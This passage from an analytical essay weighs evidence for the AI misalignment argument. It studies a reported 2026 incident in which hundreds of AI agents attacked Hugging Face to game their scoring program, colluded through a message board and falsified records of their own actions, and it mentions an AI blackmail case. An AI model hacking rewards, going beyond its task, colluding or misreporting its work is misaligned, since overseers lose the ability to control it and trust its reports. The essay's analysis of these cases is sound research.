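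OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, many of which were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents wanted to trick the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. They recognised that this was outside their task. Some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small experiments. Whenever the agents gave a reason for tampering, they said they were trying to fool the scoring program, not people.

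The incident with these 700 agents is closer to one observation of one training run than to 700 independent failures, though it provides a great deal of detail about how the model's copies behave together. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model, and they influenced one another through the message board. Multiplying the odds by 5 for each agent would therefore badly overcount the evidence.

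Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack they were investigating. They found that it often adopted the attackers' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The five-outcome example covers assistants in public use, so the incident doesn't fit it. If we extended the outcomes to include internal tests, some people would classify the attack as outcome D, frequent sabotage. We couldn't reuse the factors of 2 to 15 in favour of misalignment, because nobody assigned the probabilities behind them with internal tests in mind. An optimist might expect no sabotage by public assistants but still see a fair chance of it in a hacking test without the usual safeguards.

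### Scheming, reward-seeking and poor containment

The agents wrote openly about cheating in their chains of thought and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, whereas a schemer would have hidden its plans. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh saw no sign in the incident of scheming or of an attempt to mislead users. The August report complicates this a little, since the agents did practise deception on the scoring program. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents could easily have been sneakier if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Such conspicuous misconduct has a low probability under the concealment reading.

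*Reward-seeking* is a better explanation. A reward-seeking model tries to get a high score by whatever means work, including ones its developers would forbid. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the research model cheated in increasingly complex ways during training, and that training reinforced the cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board. The agents continued the attack even after they had the right answers, because they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

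Simple reward-seeking doesn't explain why some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the others. Cotra had not expected this, and says the agents pressed one another to make such sacrifices "in a very human way". If assuming that the model had also learned to cooperate with other agents raises the probability of the sacrifices from 0.1 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 5 in favor of reward-seeking with cooperation. Some independent evidence supports that assumption. OpenAI trains models to work in teams on certain tasks, and during training it found rare cases in which agents without team tools contacted other agents anyway.

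Other writers blamed the test's design. VUB professor Ann Dooms argued that talk of AI as if it were human distracts from serious technical blunders. OpenAI concedes several. It had not applied its usual safeguards or monitoring to these tests, and one of its teams had noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. But poor containment explains how the agents could get out, not why they tried. We can separate the two:

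P(attack) = P(escape is possible) × P(agents use it, if it is possible)

Suppose escape was possible with probability 0.5. If it was possible, agents with the intended goals would have used it with probability 0.02, and reward-seeking agents with probability 0.4. The probability of the attack is then 0.01 for agents with the intended goals and 0.2 for reward-seeking agents. The likelihood ratio is 20 however bad the containment was, provided it was equally bad in both cases.

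In *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, Newport attributes the behaviour to the unpredictability of language models, an explanation that would raise the 0.02. He notes that the exercise's creators often saw models use a weakness other than the one they had been given. Unpredictability could explain why one agent strayed from its task, but it explains less well why hundreds pursued the same aim for days. An odd idea could, however, have spread from one agent to the rest through the board.

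The incident also tests the assumptions behind the three explanations of the earlier record. Defenders of the human-drives explanation can point to the peer pressure, and to agents that refused to join because they thought the attack was unethical. A later experiment supports Garriga-Alonso's view. When OpenAI gave its model the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. However, the original instructions already limited the agents to the specified weakness, so agents that knew they were out of bounds and carried on were not misjudging what people wanted.

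### What people had written beforehand

Writers had stated the reward-seeking explanation more clearly in advance than any other. Astral Codex Ten cites *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, which predicted that training models on long tasks would give them goals based on succeeding at those tasks. Astral Codex Ten also lists circumstances that make the attack less surprising, such as the hacking exercise and the missing safeguards.

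Optimists had also predicted part of this. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues named *reward hacking*, which is getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend, among the most plausible future risks. So models' cheating can't favour *AI 2027* over their view by much. The scale of the cheating might favour it more, because they described reward hacking as far removed from catastrophe, while *AI 2027* treated goals like getting a high score as a step towards it.

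The attack counts more clearly against two other statements. Garriga-Alonso had written that models hacked their rewards far less than he would have expected, and that every release seemed to reduce the problem. He also didn't believe that data-centre security was really a problem, because companies could isolate their software well enough. In March 2026, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* called it good news that models showed no very significant scheming or collusion, because this allowed developers to use models to monitor one another, and it gave reason to hope that the trend would continue. Hundreds of agents colluded four months later, but the essay had warned that developers needed to keep watching for this and had called for more work on systems with very many agents.

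Cotra's surprise is harder to use as evidence. She had expected a few agents looking for answers, and now thinks the incident is more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Even if her earlier view gave the attack a probability of only 1%, the attack supports the misalignment argument only if it was more probable under that argument than under alignment by default.

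Whether the July attack supports the misalignment argument again depends on how the argument is read. Suppose the attack had a probability of 0.05 under alignment by default, 0.20 if the argument is about reward-seeking, and 0.03 if it is about scheming. The attack then favours the argument by a factor of 4 on the reward-seeking reading and counts against it by a factor of 1.7 on the scheming reading. The reward-seeking reading needs a further premise to imply catastrophe. Some alignment researchers argue that a sufficiently capable reward-seeker would disempower people to secure its score, and that training against visible cheating may leave only the kind that is hardest to detect. OpenAI is relying on training to teach models to stop when a task is impossible. We can't tell from the July attack which of them is right, because the model involved had not yet received this training.

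## Recovering a likelihood from forecasts, bets and past updates

The probabilities for the July attack were invented, because nobody on either side had published any beforehand. But people sometimes reveal a likelihood without stating one, and we can try to infer it from how they changed their minds, what they forecast and what they were willing to bet on.

### What a change of mind implies

In the 2024 discussion of MIRI's communications strategy, a commenter who sided with Barnett argued that MIRI's theory must have been falsifiable all along. People at MIRI seemed to have grown more confident of catastrophe over the years. An observation can justify such a rise only if it was more probable if the theory is true than if it is false, so the opposite observation should have made them less confident. The commenter added that people sympathetic to MIRI tend to deny this.

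The argument rests on *conservation of expected evidence*, the rule that a person's present probability for a hypothesis H must equal the average of the probabilities they would have after learning whether an event E occurred:

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

Suppose someone gave catastrophe a probability of 50% and gave language models a 70% chance of becoming very capable within five years. The models became very capable, and the person moved to 60%. They should also have been ready to drop to 27% if the models had stalled, because the two possible updated probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must average 50%. The odds of catastrophe rose from 1 to 1.5, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so this person treated capable models as 1.5 times as probable if catastrophe was coming as if it was not.

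The commenter's argument shows that some other outcome would have been evidence against MIRI, but not that it would have been strong evidence. If the same person had given capable models only a 10% chance, a stall would have lowered their estimate from 50% to 48.9%.

A defender of MIRI could fairly reply that people also change their minds by thinking. The rule describes an ideal reasoner who has already noticed every consequence of what they know, while a real person can become more pessimistic after finding a flaw in a plan for alignment. But a person who went from 50% to 95% needs a combined Bayes factor of 19, and they can't attribute part of that factor to thinking and also claim the same part as a successful prediction.

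The rise might also have nothing to do with AI systems' goals. Carlsmith gives an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. You reach the one-mile point and see no sign, so there must be a waterfall. Your chance of dying rises to 10%, although you have learned nothing about the waterfall's size. Someone who grows more worried as AI improves may likewise have learned only that powerful AI is coming.

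Carlsmith also recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern but "only a priori arguments for comfort". This violates conservation of expected evidence, as does learning from AI's failures but not from its successes.

### Predictable updates

Under conservation of expected evidence, people can still predict which way the next piece of evidence will probably move them. In Carlsmith's example, someone who is 99% sure that a candidate won an election expects the newspaper to raise their confidence to 100%, with a 1% chance that it will drop to zero.

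He applied this to AI in 2023, using a then hypothetical GPT-6. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart", and you would put doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Your probability of doom now should then be 42%. These numbers imply a likelihood function, in which a scary-smart GPT-6 has a probability of 0.95 if doom is coming and 0.69 if it isn't, a ratio of 1.38.

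Carlsmith worries about people who can't take a distant possibility seriously. Such a person might put AI risk at 20% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which gives 18% overall. Then they encounter the model, feel frightened and jump to 50%. Their forecast implied a likelihood ratio of 1.14, but their reaction implies one of 4.6 for the same observation.

In such a case Carlsmith usually trusts the later self, who has seen more. He makes an exception for people who know they are biased, such as a nervous flyer whose estimate of the chance of a crash rises on boarding. The earlier number is useful to someone translating an argument because the outcome couldn't have influenced it, but it may reflect a failure of imagination, as Carlsmith thinks his own did. He had once put the probability of doom by 2070 at 5% and of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%, which implied a risk of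 under 8% if such systems arrived. He soon decided that he would be far more frightened than that if they actually did.

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely you can think it is that your probability will rise sharply. If your probability is p and you have a chance q of someday reaching x times p, the average of your future probabilities is at least q × x × p. That average must equal p, so q can be at most 1/x. Someone who puts doom at 1% should therefore see at most a 10% chance of ever putting it at 10%. The same limit applies to a pessimist who puts doom at 95%, and so survival at 5%, who should see at most a 10% chance of ever putting survival at 50%.

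This lets us check whether someone really believes the low probability they state. Carlsmith imagines a sceptic who will take the risk seriously once conventional academic journals do. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that *Nature* will publish a paper taking the risk seriously, and would then raise their probability of the risk to 1%, their probability should already be at least 0.1%.

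### From conditional forecasts to a likelihood

We needn't wait for people to change their minds. We can ask them in advance what they would think if a particular event happened. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe C at 0.20, the probability of some event E at 0.40, and the probability of catastrophe if E happens at 0.30. Then:

P(E | C) = 0.30 × 0.40 / 0.20 = 0.60

P(E | not C) = 0.70 × 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.35

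The event is 1.71 times as probable if catastrophe is coming. If the event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 0.40/0.65, or 0.62, and the forecaster should lower their probability of catastrophe to 13%.

A forecaster's answers can also contradict each other. Catastrophe together with E can't be more probable than catastrophe alone, so a forecaster with these two figures for catastrophe can't consistently give E a probability above two thirds. The ratio is rough, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If the 0.30 had been 0.25, the ratio would be 1.33, and if it had been 0.35, 2.15.

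A more serious problem is that the forecaster's 0.20 may be the product of two probabilities, such as a 50% chance that someone builds superhuman AI in the period and a 40% chance that it then leads to catastrophe. Suppose E is a large jump in AI ability that raises the first probability to 75% and leaves the second unchanged. The probability of catastrophe becomes 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30, which is the forecaster's answer. The whole ratio of 1.71 then comes from the speed of progress, and E gives no evidence about whether training produces acceptable goals. To get a likelihood for the misalignment argument, we would have to ask for the chance of catastrophe given superhuman AI, with and without E.

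### Concerned and sceptical forecasters

The best-known attempt to collect such forecasts on AI risk is an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, after domain experts and generalist forecasters disagreed widely in a tournament the previous summer. The institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) summarises the outcome.

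There were 22 participants. The concerned group, made up of domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly *superforecasters* (people with excellent records at predicting world events), put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for *cruxes*, here meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

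One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two groups, roughly 20 percentage points, by about one point. Neither group moved much towards the other during the project.

The numbers below show why a good question can close so little of the gap. The first row is from the study and the rest are invented.

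| | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% |
| Probability of the event | 40% | 10% |
| Catastrophe if it happens | 30% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 13.3% | 0.08% |
| Bayes factor if it happens | 1.7 | 4.2 |

If the event happens, the sceptics react more strongly, but whether the disagreement narrows depends on the scale. The gap between the groups' probabilities grows from about 20 percentage points to 29.5, while the ratio of their odds falls from 208 to 85.

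Conservation of expected evidence means that neither group expects its own estimate to change on average. If both groups gave the event the same probability, the expected gap between their estimates, in percentage points, would therefore stay the same. A question can be expected to narrow the gap only if the groups disagree about how likely the event is. In the table they do, and an observer who thinks the event has a 25% chance expects the gap to shrink to 17.3 points. Groups that disagree about 2100 but agree about the next few years will find no question about those years that can be expected to narrow their gap.

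The definition of the outcome also explains some of the disagreement. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and counted major population declines and very low well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) later described the project in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* tried to find better questions. Experts drew up simplified networks of linked questions about AI, and eight forecasters then judged how much they would learn about human extinction by 2100 from the answer to each one. The new questions that would resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. That is a large improvement, though the panel was small and popular questions are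 a low standard.

*The Rationale-Shaped Hole at the Heart of Forecasting* praises the adversarial collaboration above similar projects for measuring how much of the disagreement its cruxes explain, but says readers still can't use those cruxes to improve their models of the world. This is a weakness for anyone translating an argument. A participant's numbers may imply that self-copying AI favours catastrophe by 1.7 to 1, but they don't include the auxiliary assumptions behind that ratio. Someone who shares the participant's worry for different reasons can't tell whether to adopt it.

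The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a public collection of the study's code and data, contains each participant's conditional forecasts under an alias. Readers can therefore examine how much forecasts differ within a camp instead of relying on a median.

### The search for a bet

Bets put more pressure on people than surveys do, because each side has to name a number that the other will dispute. In 2021 Christiano offered to bet Yudkowsky on any subject Yudkowsky chose related to AI, science or technology. Christiano kept seeing events that looked like evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and more that looked like evidence against it. He knew that he might be misjudging in hindsight what that view implied, which a bet made in advance would correct for.

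Yudkowsky and Christiano found almost nothing to bet on. Yudkowsky said both would extrapolate straight-line trends while these were available, even though they expected different eventual outcomes. They were also interested in different quantities. Christiano forecast revenues and investment, which Yudkowsky had never tried to become an expert in.

Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a bet on romantic chatbots, though neither gave a probability. Christiano said he would be pretty surprised if the chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky's impression was that the chatbots would earn that much before cars could drive themselves anywhere, but he worried that someone might earn the $10 billion by building a city around existing self-driving cars.

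Yudkowsky named some events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. One was that the world economy would double within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth but saw no satisfying way to settle the bet, since Yudkowsky would be proved right only shortly before the end. Another was that someone would spend $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano did not expect this until after humanity had dealt with the risk of misalignment, so it offered no early test either.

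### The gold medal

The bet Yudkowsky and Christiano did find was about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which top school students from around the world attempt six very hard problems. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave an AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 under the rules of a proposed challenge. Yudkowsky doubled this to at least 16%. Christiano at first thought gold by 2025 was out of reach, but settled on 8% after looking up old problems and medal thresholds.

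In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, Christiano recorded the terms and how he would change his mind. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of a sudden takeoff in AI ability from 30% to 50%. Together with his 8% probability of gold, this implies that the likelihood of gold was 13% if takeoff would be sudden and 6% if it would be gradual, a ratio of 2.3. It also implies that if no AI won gold, he should have lowered his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to only about 28%.

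Christiano also made Yudkowsky's forecast of "at least 16%" definite, because it would have let Yudkowsky claim afterwards that he had meant 40%. He invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure and otherwise treated the forecast as exactly 16%. Gold would then favour Yudkowsky by a factor of 0.16/0.08, or 2, which Christiano called one bit of credit, and failure to win gold would favour Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1.

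In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini solved five of the six IMO problems and scored 35 points out of 42. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the model worked within the contest's time limit and that the IMO's own coordinators graded its solutions. OpenAI announced that a model of its own had solved the same five problems. Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true, and a public market on the question resolved to yes.

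The Bayes factor is therefore 2, provided the two men were forecasting the same event. On the market's page, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano discussed a possible difference between their forecasts. He had meant a system built before the contest, whereas Yudkowsky had written about the capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given about 10% if attempts were allowed until the end of the year, which would reduce the factor to 1.6.

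A factor of 2 between two forecasts is much weaker evidence about the outlooks behind them. Christiano had warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Automated theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate and had received little investment, so a surprise there didn't contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded and valuable fields. He later attributed part of his low forecast to overestimating how hard his own subject was, and to Yudkowsky choosing the topic on which they differed most. But he also admitted that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he had been wrong about AI as well.

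Suppose a fifth of each man's forecast came from his general view of AI, and the rest came from a 12% guess that either might have made. The probability of gold is then 0.128 on Yudkowsky's view and 0.112 on Christiano's, so the factor falls from 2 to 1.14. Before the result, one commenter proposed an even smaller factor of 1.05.

The medal may also have been a poor measure of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems AI solved happened to be no harder than ones it could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. A slightly different set of problems could have reversed the result of the bet without any change in the AI.

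The factor is close to 1 for the misalignment argument, since the two men disagreed here about the pace of progress and not about AI's goals. Their failure to find a better bet supports Kokotajlo's point that rival theories with the same predictions are equally untested, but only for the questions they tried, which were nearly all about ability and money. They could have bet on how often a model trained to be honest in one setting would deceive people in another.

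### Reconstructing what people left out

Most people who argue about AI in public never make a forecast or a bet. Some researchers have tried to recover the missing premises from what these people say. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent people in AI.

Several language models summarised each guest's statements about AI, picked out the conclusions and listed the premises behind each. Two models did every task separately, and a third combined their answers. The models labelled each premise as a definition, a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement, and noted whether the guest had stated it or left it implicit. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting arguments and found nothing invented. Neither had reservations about 196 of them.

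The arguments for 76% of the 1,943 conclusions needed at least one premise the guest hadn't stated. About a third of causal claims were implicit, compared with fewer than a tenth of factual ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, argued that controlling superintelligence forever would require software with no bugs for a hundred years or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever built complex software and kept it free of bugs indefinitely.

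Koçak and colleagues then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for where they conflicted. Causal claims made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the basic disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the disagreements. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the disagreements. Yampolskiy and the optimist Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, agreed that extinction would be unacceptable but disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

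This fits the dispute over Claude's blackmail and Grok's outbursts, where both sides agreed on what happened but disagreed about what would cause such behavior. It also suggests looking for auxiliary assumptions among causal claims, which speakers leave out much more often than facts.

But the method recovers premises without attaching probabilities to them, and more than one premise can usually fill the gap. Suppose a guest says that AI assistants are polite, so alignment is going well. The argument becomes coherent if we add either that misaligned assistants would almost always be rude or that politeness is slightly more common among aligned assistants. The first premise might imply a Bayes factor of 10 and the second a factor of 1.1. A language model that picks one is interpreting the argument, and it assumes that the speaker meant to be coherent.

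Koçak and colleagues claim only to describe the reasoning people express, which may differ from the reasoning that convinced them, and they don't judge whether it is sound. They also compare guests who never met. If the guests had talked to each other, they might have resolved some of the conflicts by explaining what they meant.

### One person's forecast and the argument

Even a precise forecast reflects everything its author believes, not just their views about AI. Two pessimists might both put the probability of catastrophe at 20% but respond differently if researchers caught an AI sabotaging its own safety tests. The first takes this as a sign of bad goals and would raise the forecast to 40%. The second agrees about the AI's goals but expects the scandal to frighten governments into strict regulation, and would lower the forecast to 10%. Their forecasts imply likelihood ratios of 2.7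 and 0.44 for the same event, though they agree about what it shows about AI. Averaging their answers to 25% gives a ratio of 1.3, which neither of them believes.

A better method would be to ask people to assume the misalignment argument is correct and fill in a table of probabilities for the five outcomes, as in the test for partisan readings. Political expectations would matter less because the outcomes concern how AI systems behave, not whether humanity survives.

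Supporters of the argument would still give different answers, and none of them could answer for the others. If Yudkowsky had written down that assistants would often deceive their users, and they didn't, that would count fully against his version of the argument. It wouldn't count against the version held by another pessimist who had given frequent deception a low probability.
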